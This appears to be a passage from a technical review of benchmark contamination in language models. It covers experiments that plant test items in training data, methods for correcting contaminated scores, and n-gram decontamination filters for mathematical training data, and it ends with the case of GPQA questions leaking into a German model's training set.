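The most striking claim from these experiments is that a single copy of the test set can be worth more than unlimited computing power spent on clean data. For each number of copies, *R*, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts loss from pretraining compute, *C*:

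*L*(*C*, *R*) = *E*(*R*) + *C*₀(*R*) · *C*^(−*b*(*R*))

*L* is the average loss per token on the MATH test set, and *C*₀ and *b* describe how it falls as compute grows. *E*(*R*) is the loss that would remain with infinite compute, estimated at 3.594 for clean data and 0.0347 for 316 copies. With just one copy, almost all the models had a loss below 3.594, the estimated minimum for clean training.

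This depends heavily on extrapolation. The clean curve comes from single runs of five small models, covering only about a hundredfold range of compute. A loss of 3.594 corresponds to a perplexity of 36, as if the model were choosing among 36 equally likely tokens at each step. That seems far too high for a model of unlimited size, so the true limit is probably lower.

The claim is also about loss. Training on a single copy had a measurable effect on the loss of these small models, but they still scored no better on the problems than clean models.

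### Forgetting through further training

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) planted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks in the training data. They repeated different groups of questions 4 to 144 times within the same training run and held out 10,000 questions for comparison. This takes less compute than training a model for each number of copies, but exposure to one question can help a model answer another. They found near-duplicates in all the benchmarks and had to filter them out.

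The table shows accuracy in percent for models trained on the compute-optimal amount of data.

| Parameters | Held out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

More training data weakened the effect. In the smallest model, 12 copies raised accuracy by 18 points when it trained on twice the compute-optimal amount of data, but had no detectable effect at 15 times the compute-optimal amount. When the team planted all the copies early in training, the accuracy gain disappeared after the model trained on about five times the compute-optimal amount of fresh text, even for questions repeated 144 times. When they reused the same 100 million tokens instead of fresh text, the model stopped forgetting before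 the gain disappeared.

The effect of exposure also faded quickly in a larger model. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained copy of OLMo-7B, an open model, and inserted four benchmarks into its training data four times each. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points, but 87% of that gain was gone after 13% of the remaining training.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens, seven times the compute-optimal amount. Four copies added about 1 point and 144 copies added 19. The effect of 144 copies planted early was still statistically significant after long further training. Bordt and colleagues' phrase "completely forgotten" is therefore too strong for heavily repeated questions.

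One cause of forgetting is weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step. If *γ* is the learning rate and *λ* the decay setting, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − *γλ*. With *γ* = 0.0003 and *λ* = 0.1, only about 5% of an update's direct contribution remains after 100,000 steps. In the team's experiments, models forgot faster than this calculation predicts.

By this calculation, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. These are rough estimates, since early data also influences all the updates that follow. Even if they are correct, benchmark questions seen during the other 90% of Llama's training could still have affected its scores.

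### Why late exposure matters more

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025, *Hubble*) trained pairs of same-sized models, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair was also trained on planted text, which included up to 256 copies of individual questions from five benchmarks. As in the earlier experiments, the larger models memorised questions after fewer copies, and a larger corpus weakened memorisation.

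They also varied when their smaller models saw the planted text. When they planted the text only in the first quarter of training, the final model showed no sign of having memorised it. Planting it only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading it throughout training.

Bordt and colleagues had instead found the strongest effect for questions whose copies were evenly spread. But *Hubble* is a better test of timing because it deliberately moved all the copies, while Bordt and colleagues sorted questions by where random copies happened to fall. Post-training comes last, so test items in its data are a particular concern.

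Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,000 clean examples and another on about 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six complete reasoning benchmarks. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the clean copy. On AIME 2025, the contaminated copy scored 40.0%, compared with 21.7% for the clean copy.

The contaminated model solved only 40% of AIME 2025 problems, even after training on each of them three times. Another copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, solved 60.0%. Assuming that exposure gives a model the correct answer to every leaked problem would therefore exaggerate its effect.

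### A gain that returned after clean post-training

A benchmark gain that fades during pretraining can come back later. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued the pretraining of four models with between 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, two from Qwen2.5 and two from Gemma 3. They used 25 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics exercises. In one version of the data, they added five copies of the test splits of GSM8K and the programming benchmark MBPP to the first 2 billion tokens.

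The contaminated models' GSM8K scores rose just after the exposure, then fell back to about the level of their clean counterparts' scores. Kocyigit and Yildirim then gave both versions the same clean post-training on the GSM8K training split, using supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions in one experiment and reinforcement learning with GRPO in another. In nearly every case, the contaminated model then scored at least 2 points higher than its clean counterpart, and the gap reached 4 points for the smallest model. Fine-tuning produced a larger gap than reinforcement learning in all but the smallest model.

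Gaps this small are uncertain. For two independent scores near 50% on 1,000 problems, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 4 points. This margin leaves out variation between training runs, since each condition had only one run. The main evidence is that the same pattern appeared across models and in both mathematics and programming. The starting models' training data may already have contained GSM8K, in which case the experiment measured the effect of five additional copies.

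To see whether the models had gained a more general skill, Kocyigit and Yildirim tested them on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems. Supervised fine-tuning widened the gap between the contaminated and clean models on GSM8K but not on GSM-Plus. Reinforcement learning widened it on both, though less on GSM-Plus.

Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that reinforcement learning turned some of the leaked material into more general ability. That is possible, but GSM-Plus is a weak test of it because a model could solve these variants by remembering the methods for the original problems. The similar result in programming is better evidence because it was measured on a separate benchmark, HumanEval. The planted copies also used the same prompt format as the evaluation, and Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect this contributed to the gains.

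The larger models gained more on GSM8K than on GSM-Plus after supervised fine-tuning, but more on GSM-Plus after reinforcement learning. Two sizes in each family are too few to predict what happens in much larger models.

### Whether fine-tuning hides or reveals leaked items

Schaeffer and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They fine-tuned their small models on the MATH training split and measured the loss on the test split before and after. Fine-tuning lowered the loss for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies, made no difference at 10, and raised the loss for models that had seen more than 10.

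Schaeffer and colleagues compared a contaminated model's scores before and after fine-tuning, whereas Kocyigit and Yildirim compared a contaminated model with a clean one after both had been fine-tuned. Suppose fine-tuning lowers a contaminated model's score from 60% to 50% and raises an otherwise identical clean model's from 30% to 40%. The contaminated model has lost some of what it memorised, but its score is still inflated by 10 points.

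The amount and timing of exposure also differed. Schaeffer's models had dozens of copies spread through their pretraining data and memorized the solutions almost word for word, so fine-tuning on other text could easily disturb that memory. Fine-tuning did teach them something more general, since it lowered their loss on problems with changed numbers in 14 of 17 conditions. Kocyigit and Yildirim's models had already lost nearly all their measurable advantage after 23 billion further tokens, so fine-tuning could remove little more. Their models could also solve many GSM8K problems, and practice may have helped them use what remained of the advantage.

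Fine-tuning on a clean training split can therefore weaken strong word-for-word memories and bring out weak ones. The evidence for both effects comes from small models, and no experiment varied only the number of copies. Fine-tuning does not turn a contaminated score into a clean one. Reinforcement learning does not either, since Wang and colleagues' contaminated model kept a 5-point advantage after clean GRPO training, as described earlier.

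### Whether the gain survives rewording

The evidence on rewording also looks contradictory. Singh (2026) found in *LeakScale* that gains from exposure persisted after rewording. Singh taught models arbitrary facts they could not have worked out. Each task had a code and four possible values, and a private list determined which value matched the code. Choosing the correct value produced a working database query or Python program.

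Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, for each model and type of task. Each adapter learned a different half of the facts. Singh could then score every task with both the adapter trained on its answer and the one that was not, so differences in difficulty cancelled out.

Exposure raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B by 3.2 to 10.7 points from the 25% expected by guessing. The gains were 3.2 to 10.3 points on paraphrased tasks and 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh also renamed the tables or data fields.

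These tasks kept their original identifying code when reworded, so the model could still use it to recall the answer. In mathematics, this would be like rewording an AIME problem but leaving its year and number in the prompt. Schaeffer's models had no such code to use, and they had to reproduce a whole solution rather than pick one of four values.

The size of Singh's gains is also not a general estimate, because each fact appeared 64 times in training and Singh ran the adapters at only 28% to 44% of full strength.

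Other experiments suggest that much of the gain depends on wording or format. In *Hubble*, models trained on paraphrased MMLU questions could not answer the originals. Models trained on multiple-choice versions of WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, did worse on fill-in-the-blank versions the more copies they had seen.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reports similar results for Llama 2 models. When questions were paraphrased, models trained on the test items lost 18.7 points more accuracy than clean models did. Models trained only on the legitimate training split showed no such extra loss. The comparison with clean models was necessary because even they scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases of one benchmark, HellaSwag.

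Dekoninck and colleagues found that fine-tuning on GSM8K test items also raised scores on reworded versions of those items. A model is probably more likely to keep its gain when items are reworded if it can already do the mathematics or only needs to recall a short answer.

### The effect of what leaked

The same number of copies can have very different effects. The table compares the experiments that planted between 3 and 10 copies.

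| Leaked material | Model | When it appeared | Copies | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 350 million parameters, 7 billion tokens | Throughout pretraining | 4 | 11 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 1.5 billion parameters, 210 billion tokens | Throughout pretraining | 4 | About 1 |
| MATH problems with solutions | 344 million parameters, 7 billion tokens | Throughout pretraining | 10 | About 0 |
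| GSM8K test split | 0.5 to 4 billion parameters | Early in 25 billion further tokens | 5 | About 0, then mostly 2 to 4 after post-training |
| Six reasoning benchmarks | 7 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | 3 | 10.8 |

The clearest comparison is between the 350-million-parameter model exposed to multiple-choice questions and the 344-million-parameter model exposed to MATH. Both were trained on similar amounts of educational web text. Four copies of the multiple-choice questions raised the score by 11 points, but 10 copies of MATH had almost no effect. A model needs only a slight preference for the right option to answer a multiple-choice question correctly, but if it cannot do the mathematics in a MATH problem, it has to reproduce a long solution.

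Multiple-choice results may therefore overstate how easily a few copies of test problems in the training data inflate mathematics scores. Capable models could be an exception, since they may need only a hint or the final answer.

### Correcting a score with planted items

Developers can estimate what a contaminated model would have scored without exposure by planting some test items in the training data. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding these items at known rates. Because developers know which items the model saw, they can check how well a measure such as Min-K%++ identifies exposure, then use it to estimate the exposure of other items.

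The proposed correction is:

corrected score = (1/*n*) Σ [*m*ᵢ*c*ᵢ + (1 − *m*ᵢ)*y*ᵢ]

Here *n* is the number of test items, *m*ᵢ is the estimated probability that the model saw item *i*, and *c*ᵢ is the estimated probability that the model would have answered the item correctly without having seen it. The value of *y*ᵢ is 1 if the model's actual answer was correct and 0 if not. For example, a correct answer with *m*ᵢ = 0.9 and *c*ᵢ = 0.4 counts as 0.36 + 0.10 = 0.46 of a point. The researchers used another model's confidence in the correct answer to estimate *c*ᵢ.

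The test used the 8-billion-parameter *Hubble* models and samples of 500 MMLU questions, 30% of which had leaked. The clean twin's score served as the true score. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points. The simpler correction just gives less weight to questions the model had probably seen.

| Leaked questions | No correction | Less weight for seen items | Full correction |
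|---|---|---|---|
| 1 copy, chosen at random | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 16 copies, chosen at random | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 64 or 256 copies, chosen at random | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| 64 or 256 copies, easy questions | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| 64 or 256 copies, hard questions | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The full correction works well when the leaked questions are random and the training data contains many copies of them. It makes the score less accurate when the leaked questions are easy, because the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway. When they are hard, a large error remains after the correction. A developer therefore needs some idea of which questions leaked before relying on the corrected score.

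Ten planted items were enough to calibrate the exposure estimate, but estimating *c*ᵢ required several hundred. The method also needs access to the training process, so outsiders cannot apply it to a finished model. The researchers tested it only on exact copies of questions with short answers, and it may not work as well for reworded mathematics problems with long solutions.

### Choosing between few-shot and fine-tuned evaluation

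Neither few-shot nor fine-tuned evaluation removes the effect of exposure. If a few copies of the test data appeared early in pretraining, the few-shot score may be almost unaffected, but fine-tuning could add a few points that are due to exposure. If many copies appeared, or they appeared late, the few-shot score may be badly inflated. Fine-tuning might reduce that inflation but is unlikely to remove it.

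None of these experiments compared few-shot with zero-shot prompts on leaked mathematics problems, so they don't show whether examples in the prompt change the effect of exposure. Kocyigit and Yildirim tested only zero-shot prompts because solved examples might have interacted with the format of the planted copies.

Testers therefore need a separate check for exposure in both few-shot and fine-tuned evaluation. They can score the model on the old benchmark and on new problems of similar difficulty, before and after fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning raises the score on the old benchmark from 60% to 72% and the score on the new problems from 58% to 66%. The extra 4-point gain on the old benchmark could come from recalled test items, but with a few hundred problems in each set, it could also be chance.

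In train-before-test rankings, if one model may have seen the test split and another probably did not, a lead of 2 to 4 points for the first after fine-tuning is weak evidence that it is better. Developers should also repeat their checks after post-training, because inflation may appear then even if the base model showed none.

### What to expect from much larger models

Larger models memorise from fewer copies, but a larger training corpus dilutes those copies and gives the model more time to forget them. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger at the scale of frontier models.

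Forgetting may also reduce the effect of contamination less in the largest models than in small ones. Llama 3 70B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times its compute-optimal amount. If Llama 3 405B trained on a similar number, it used less than twice its compute-optimal amount. Bordt and colleagues found that the effect of even heavy contamination faded after about five times the compute-optimal amount, but at twice that optimal amount, 12 copies still added 18 points in their smallest model.

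A stronger model also has less to gain from exposure to problems it can already solve. Harder benchmarks leave more room for inflation, but Schaeffer and colleagues expect that memorising harder problems may take more copies. They also warn that real reasoning ability could interact with memorised material in ways their models were too small to show. Applying a dose from these experiments to a frontier model would therefore be guesswork.

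Developers could instead measure the effect in their own models by planting a few hundred newly written mathematics problems in the training data at known rates and finding how many copies it takes to raise the model's score. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in a single pretraining run by changing 1.8% of the data, with little effect on the model's overall performance. The planted problems would take up a far smaller share of a frontier model's training data.

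## Removing benchmark problems from mathematical training data

Correcting a score after training works only in favourable cases, so developers try to remove test problems before training begins. They use the searches described earlier to find copies, but must still decide which benchmarks to search for, how close a match must be and how much text to delete. Stricter settings catch more leaked problems but also remove more useful mathematics.

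The work has five steps:

1. List every benchmark that the developer plans to report, with the sources of its problems and any copies, translations or altered versions.
2. Choose the text to search for and the rule for a match.
3. Choose what to delete after a match: the passage, the whole document or the whole dataset.
4. Apply the rule to the data for pretraining, mid-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses smaller, more specialised collections.
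5. Log every deletion, along with the matches that someone reviewed and decided to keep.

### Which benchmarks to filter against

A filter needs the exact files and fields that hold the test questions. Hugging Face's *smollm3 evaluation datasets*, a working list for the small open model SmolLM3, gives the subset and column to use for each benchmark. According to its notes, one benchmark requires all 57 subsets, and one column needs preprocessing. Without such notes, a programmer could easily check only one of the 57 subsets and report the whole benchmark as clean.

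For mathematics, the list of problems to remove should go beyond the benchmark's own files, because the same problems also appear elsewhere. MATH contains AIME problems, GSM8K has been translated, and people may word a contest problem differently on a forum than in the dataset. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), which trains a model to write machine-checked proofs, compared its data with every available variant of its benchmarks. It also used provenance links, which record the problem that each training example came from. If these records exist, they can reveal a copy even when its wording has changed completely.

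*K2-Horizon* scanned its data for 208 benchmarks but deleted matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. This keeps more training data than deleting every match would, and still reduces contamination in the reported scores. But anyone who later tests the models on one of the other 190 benchmarks may get an inflated score. Developers who use this approach should therefore publish the match counts for every benchmark they scanned.

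### What the early overlap checks found

Overlap checks for the first large mathematics models measured contamination instead of removing it. Lewkowycz and colleagues looked for MATH problems in Minerva's training data. They took the 100 problems that their 62-billion-parameter model had answered correctly with the largest majorities, expecting any memorised problems to be among them. They compared each problem and its answer with 500-character chunks of their mathematical web pages, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences two texts share. Many of the 250 closest documents came from homework-help sites, but none contained any of the 100 problems.

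Lewkowycz and colleagues concluded that the MATH problems found on the web had not got through their data collection, but they checked only 100 of 5,000 problems. *Llemma* searched OpenWebMath, a public collection of mathematical web pages similar in size to Minerva's, for 30-grams from the MATH test split and found matches for 348 problems, or about 7%. Minerva's pages may have contained fewer copies, but its check may also have focused on the problems least likely to have copies. It used the problems on which the model's majorities were largest, and these are mostly easy. Of the 370 test examples with a match in *Llemma*'s data, 181 were at MATH's hardest level and only 11 at the easiest.

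Two other checks also suggest that reciting official solutions contributed little to Minerva's accuracy. Changing the wording or numbers of 20 problems did not clearly lower accuracy, although 20 is a very small sample. In the second check, 160 of the 5,000 test problems had at least one correct sampled solution with a BLEU score of 80 or more against the official one. These solutions were mostly short, and discarding samples that resembled the official text hardly changed the majority-vote score.

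*Llemma*'s developers also read 100 of the pages that matched a test question, and their counts are useful to anyone deciding what text to search for:

| What the page contained | Pages |
|---|---|
| The question without a solution | 41 |
| A different solution with the same answer | 49 |
| A different solution with a wrong or missing answer | 9 |
| The official solution | 1 |

Fifty of these pages gave the correct answer, but searching for the official solution would have found only one of them. A filter should therefore search for questions first.

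The matching pages made no clear difference to *Llemma*'s 34-billion-parameter model. At the hardest level, it solved 6.1% of the problems with a match and 6.4% of those without. But this 2023 model could solve few hard problems either way, so the result is weak grounds for leaving such pages in a stronger model's training data.

### How strict the match should be

Matching on shorter n-grams can greatly increase the number of problems deleted. *TinyGSM* compared 11 million synthetic word problems with the GSM8K test set after removing punctuation and numbers. Only 22 shared a 13-gram with a test problem, but about 38,000 shared an 8-gram. Most of these probably match only on a stock question such as "how much money does he have left over". Still, they make up only 0.35% of the set, and a developer can easily replace them, so the shorter n-gram seems the better choice for synthetic data.

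Natural text is harder to replace. *PARAMANU-GANITA* (2024), a paper on a small mathematics model, removed every text segment that shared an 8-gram with its benchmarks, which came to about 170 million words, or 3% of the corpus. *MegaMath* (2025), a public collection of 371 billion tokens, used 13-grams and removed about 0.01% of its documents. The two papers also used different corpora and benchmarks, so n-gram length explains only part of the gap.

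Removing the 3% of a corpus that most resembles benchmark problems may hurt a model more than removing a random 3%, because that text may also teach the model the most about solving such problems.

A 13-gram rule can also delete too much. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a strict check that counted a test item as contaminated if it shared any 13-gram with the training data. The check flagged a high percentage of some test sets, but Qwen2's developers judged most of the flags to be false positives, mainly in mathematics and programming, where the same equations and lines of code are widely reused.

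The Qwen team's remedy, described in the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), was to remove a text only if it shares a 13-gram with a benchmark problem and their longest common subsequence covers more than 60% of the text. This subsequence, also used by ROUGE-L, is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. An AIME problem that shares only its closing request for m+n with a benchmark problem is therefore kept. The ferry problem with new numbers is removed, since it shares a 13-gram with the original and 29 of its 32 words appear in the same order. But with the ending "in total", which breaks the shared 13-gram, the copy would stay in the data even though the subsequence covers 90% of it.

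Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes another remedy. Its filter uses both 13-grams and 7-grams but exempts 13-grams that are common in Wikipedia and the training data, such as runs of answer options like "i only" and "ii only". This is an easy way to avoid false matches, but a test problem copied onto enough web pages would itself become a common phrase, and the filter could then exempt the worst leaks.

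*AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to solve contest problems with the help of code, filters in three steps:

1. It deletes training problems identical to a test problem.
2. It deletes those whose 4-grams have a Jaccard similarity above 0.6 with a test problem's. Jaccard similarity is the number of n-grams that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either.
3. It ranks the training problems by how close their embeddings are to each test problem's and deletes the top five.

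The second step can delete a copy even after a small edit. The ferry problem has 29 4-grams. Changing one word near the middle leaves a similarity of 25/33, or 0.76, so the filter still deletes the copy. Changing two words that are far apart lowers the similarity to 21/37, or 0.57, and the copy stays. The version with three new numbers scores 17/41, or 0.41. Jaccard similarity suits collections of separate problems much better than web pages. A 1,000-word page that contains the whole ferry problem would score only 0.03, because nearly all of the page's 4-grams come from other text.

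The third step can catch rewordings, but it always removes five problems per test item. It therefore discards five harmless problems when the data contains no copy of the item, and leaves at least three rewordings when the data contains eight. *AgentMath*'s statement that no highly similar samples are left is therefore too strong. A similarity search followed by a judge, as described earlier, would avoid both errors but take more work.

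### How a rule for prose fails on mathematics

A typical filter for prose converts text to lowercase, deletes punctuation and compares 13-grams. For items too short to contain a 13-gram, it compares the whole text. Suppose the test problem is "Find the remainder when 2^100 is divided by 7", whose answer is 2. The table shows what the filter does with four pieces of training text.

| Training text | Leaks the test problem? | Result |
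|---|---|---|
| "What remainder does 2^100 leave on division by 7?" | Yes | Kept |
| "Quel est le reste de la division de 2^100 par 7 ?" | Yes | Kept |
| "Since 2^3 leaves remainder 1, 2^100 = (2^3)^33 · 2 leaves remainder 2." | Yes, the solution | Kept |
| "Find the remainder when 2,100 is divided by 7." | No, the answer is 0 | Deleted |

The filter gets all four wrong. It misses the reworded question, the translation and the solution because none of them is identical to the test problem. It deletes the harmless exercise because removing punctuation turns both 2^100 and 2,100 into "2100". These faults matter less in prose, where a nine-word sentence rarely stands alone and punctuation rarely changes what a passage is about.

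Better normalisation helps prevent false matches. *daVinci-Prover* uses rules designed for mathematical notation, and *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a benchmark on the mathematics of wireless communication, converts LaTeX to a more uniform form before cutting it into 13-grams. For ordinary-language problems, *daVinci-Prover* also requires the complete statement to match and to contain at least 12 content tokens. A person reviews matches based only on a theorem's name or approximate similarity. This avoids discarding good data, but short or reworded problems then need manual review, which is practical only when there are few candidates.

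An exact filter misses contest problems that other sites have copied with different notation or wording. A second search that matches problems by meaning is therefore most useful on forum collections and exercise sets, which are also small enough to make such a search practical.

When training and test problems share a template, whether to remove the training problems depends on what the benchmark should measure. *TinyGSM* removes numbers before matching, which would catch every copy of the ferry problem with new figures but would also delete legitimate practice problems built on the same sentence pattern. Qwen2.5-Math's developers went further and excluded problems from existing training sets, including MATH's own, if their concepts or structure closely resembled those of test problems.

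No filter can remove everything that helps with a particular benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues call gains on a benchmark "shallow generalization" when they come from training on data typical of that benchmark, and they found such data in Olmo 3's training corpus. Removing all such data would mean removing school mathematics. It makes more sense to delete close variants of individual test items and disclose any training aimed at the task.

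Synthetic problems are the hardest case, because a generator can reword test items on a large scale. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 on reworded GSM8K test problems, it scored 95.3%, compared with 28.7% for the original model. The original had five examples in its prompt and the trained model had none, but that difference cannot explain such a large gap. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping test items out of the generator's prompts and recording the source problem for every synthetic one. They also have to search the output for test problems, which the generator may have memorised.

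### How much to delete

Deleting only the matching passage keeps the most text. This suits long documents such as textbooks, which may contain only one borrowed exercise in hundreds of pages of explanation. But the filter may remove the question and leave its solution a few lines below.

Deleting the whole document removes both, along with everything else on the page. *MegaMath* does this for web documents. A forum page that lists a whole contest disappears even if only one of its problems is in a benchmark, but the small share of documents lost suggests that this is acceptable at web scale.

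In structured training data, *daVinci-Prover* deletes the whole example containing a match, including every piece cut from it and every later copy. It found 29 of its 2,137 evaluation problems in the mid-training data. The examples containing them came to at most 11.55 million tokens, which is about 400,000 per problem but only 0.034% of the corpus. The overlap was much higher on the miniF2F benchmark, where 16 of 244 problems matched. Leaving those examples in could have noticeably inflated the miniF2F score.

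Dropping a whole dataset makes sense if it contains many test items or if nobody can tell how its developers made it. It is also the only safe option when the dataset probably contains reworded copies of test items and there isn't enough computing power to search for them by meaning. In mathematics, this can remove many useful training problems, because a few collections supply most of the competition problems with solutions.

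If a model has already been trained, the developer can remove items from the benchmark instead. *WirelessMathBench-XL* publishes a strict subset of 3,853 of its 4,027 problems, leaving out those with a detected match in a public collection of scientific papers. It describes its match length of 13 words as a working threshold, not a proven best value, and lists which problems would remain at each other length tested. The drawback, as described earlier, is that the remaining problems may be easier or harder than those removed.

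### Filtering every stage

Small teams can search a pretraining corpus for benchmark problems. *WirelessMathBench-XL* uses a program that indexes the benchmark rather than the corpus. Running on one workstation, the program checked 12.9 billion 13-grams using about 6 gigabytes of memory. The owner of a private corpus could run the same program without showing the data to anyone.

Filtering at this stage matters most when developers compare corpora, because the comparison is fair only if the same filter has cleaned every collection. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) trained a separate 1.3-billion-parameter model on each of several mathematical collections. Training on the paper's own collection raised the GSM8K score from 2.9% to 23.8% and the MATH score from 3.0% to 13.6%.

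Post-training data needs the strictest filter. The planting experiments showed that exposure late in training has a stronger effect. Post-training datasets also contain far more copies, because people build them from contest problems. *AgentMath* removed about 8,300 of its 388,000 fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning samples, or 2.1%. Its rule of deleting the five problems nearest to each test problem accounts for at most 450 of these, if its three test contests have 30 problems each. The other 7,850 or so were exact or near copies, almost 90 for each test problem, though many were probably different solutions to the same problem.

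Developers also filter pretraining and post-training data against different lists of benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-Math, the pretraining filter covered sets such as GSM8K and MATH, while the post-training filter covered every benchmark in the Qwen2.5-Math report. The post-training filter applied to fine-tuning examples, reinforcement learning questions and the data for the reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. Filtering the reward model's data is sensible because training it on test problems could affect its scores and, through them, the model being trained.

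Newly collected problems also need to be checked for overlap with benchmarks. *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation* (2025) used 10-grams from more than a dozen mathematics test sets to filter problems from online forums. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a collection of research-level problems, shared no 14-gram or 18-gram with any benchmark problem long enough to check. Its developers point out that it could still contain paraphrases or translations of benchmark problems.

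The table compares these pipelines. The checks on Minerva and *Llemma* only measured overlap, *ResearchMath-14K* found nothing to remove, and the others removed the overlap they found.

| Project | N-gram length | Rule for a match | Text searched for | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewkowycz and colleagues | None | 250 closest documents by BLEU, read by hand | 100 MATH problems with answers | Further pretraining |
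| *Llemma* | 30 | One shared n-gram | Questions and solutions, separately | Further pretraining |
| *TinyGSM* | 13 | One shared n-gram, ignoring numbers | GSM8K test set | Fine-tuning |
| *PARAMANU-GANITA* | 8 | One shared n-gram; whole text for shorter items | Benchmark texts | Pretraining |
| *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* | 13 | One shared n-gram and a common subsequence above 60% | Questions and solutions | Pretraining and post-training |
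| *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation* | 10 | One shared n-gram | Mathematics test sets | Fine-tuning |
| *MegaMath* | 13 | One shared n-gram | Question and solution joined | Pretraining |
| *AgentMath* | 4 | Jaccard similarity above 0.6; also the five nearest by meaning | Questions | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| *ResearchMath-14K* | 14 and 18 | Any shared n-gram | Benchmark questions | Problem collection |
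| *daVinci-Prover* | None | Complete statement identical after normalisation | Questions | Mid-training |
| *K2-Horizon* | 8 | Weighted score based on shared n-grams | Benchmark items | All training data |

Training data can contain benchmark problems even when a developer reports filtering them out. The Qwen2.5-Math report describes filtering pretraining data against MATH, yet Wu and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter base model could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems word for word. Copies written in different notation may have passed the filter, or some of the training data may never have gone through it. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the data is not public.

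A log of deletions makes a filter's effects easier to check. *K2-Horizon* records every line it removes and reports 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents. About 172,000 of the matches scored 0.95 or higher, so most were nearly exact copies and a slightly different threshold would have changed little. MMLU and MMLU-Pro accounted for 85% of the matches, so the total is a poor measure of overlap with mathematics benchmarks. A useful log lists the test item, document, match score and filter version for each deletion, and breaks down the totals by benchmark and dataset.

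### Training on the training split

Training on a benchmark's training split is legitimate if the developer discloses it. *K2-Horizon*'s filter checks for matches only with GSM8K's test split, which leaves the 7,500 training problems in the data. Removing them would discard good exercises without further protecting the test set.

If a model has trained on a benchmark's training split, its few-shot score needs a label, because it is closer to a fine-tuned score than to the score of a model that has not seen the format before. The examples in the prompt may even be problems the model trained on. A label such as "8-shot, GSM8K training split in mid-training data" is enough to warn readers, and train-before-test allows a fairer comparison with models that never saw the split.

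Developers can also use a benchmark's training split without training on it. *Llemma*'s developers chose the proportions of papers, web pages and code in their data by testing which mixture gave the lowest perplexity on the MATH training split. This tuned the data slightly towards MATH, though they disclosed the choice and the perplexities varied only from 1.478 to 1.489 across the mixtures.

A benchmark's training split can contain test material. As noted earlier, MATH's training split contains reworded versions of 79 test problems. Paraphrasing the split to get more data also multiplies these near-copies, so developers should remove them first, as Qwen2.5-Math's developers tried to do.

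Paraphrasing benchmark training splits is now common. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) describe QA-base, a dataset of paraphrased training splits from 25 standard benchmarks in English and German, and compare it to similar material in Olmo 3's mid-training data. They used QA-base to train Soofi S, a 30-billion-parameter base model from a German consortium, and released both the dataset and a detailed account of the training mixture.

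### GPQA questions in Soofi S's training data

Shortly after the release, outside readers found that QA-base contained paraphrased questions from GPQA, a benchmark of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. Some were from GPQA Diamond, the subset developers most often report, and appeared in both English and machine-translated German. In July 2026, Droste and colleagues confirmed the finding and disclosed it in a revised version of their report.

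QA-base included the whole GPQA test set because the program that built it selected data labeled "train". GPQA has no training split, but its makers published all its questions as one file set, which Hugging Face labels "train" by default. Droste and colleagues write that checking the label was their responsibility. When they audited the rest of QA-base, they found the same mistake with TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. They had not reported scores on any of these, but named them so that other people would not mistake high scores for ability.

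QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data pool for annealing, the late phase of pretraining in which the learning rate falls. The GPQA Diamond score rose gradually during annealing, from 32.3% to 43.4%. This rise did not look suspicious, because the score on the programming benchmark HumanEval rose by 18.3 points over the same period. Determining how much of the 11-point gain came from the leaked questions would require training a second model without them in its data.

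The developers removed the GPQA results, recalculated the averages for every model in their comparison and withdrew a group of held-out benchmarks that had included GPQA. They also released a corrected QA-base. Their programs now check each dataset against a list of permitted splits taken from its original publication and screen the final training mixture for n-grams from the evaluation set.

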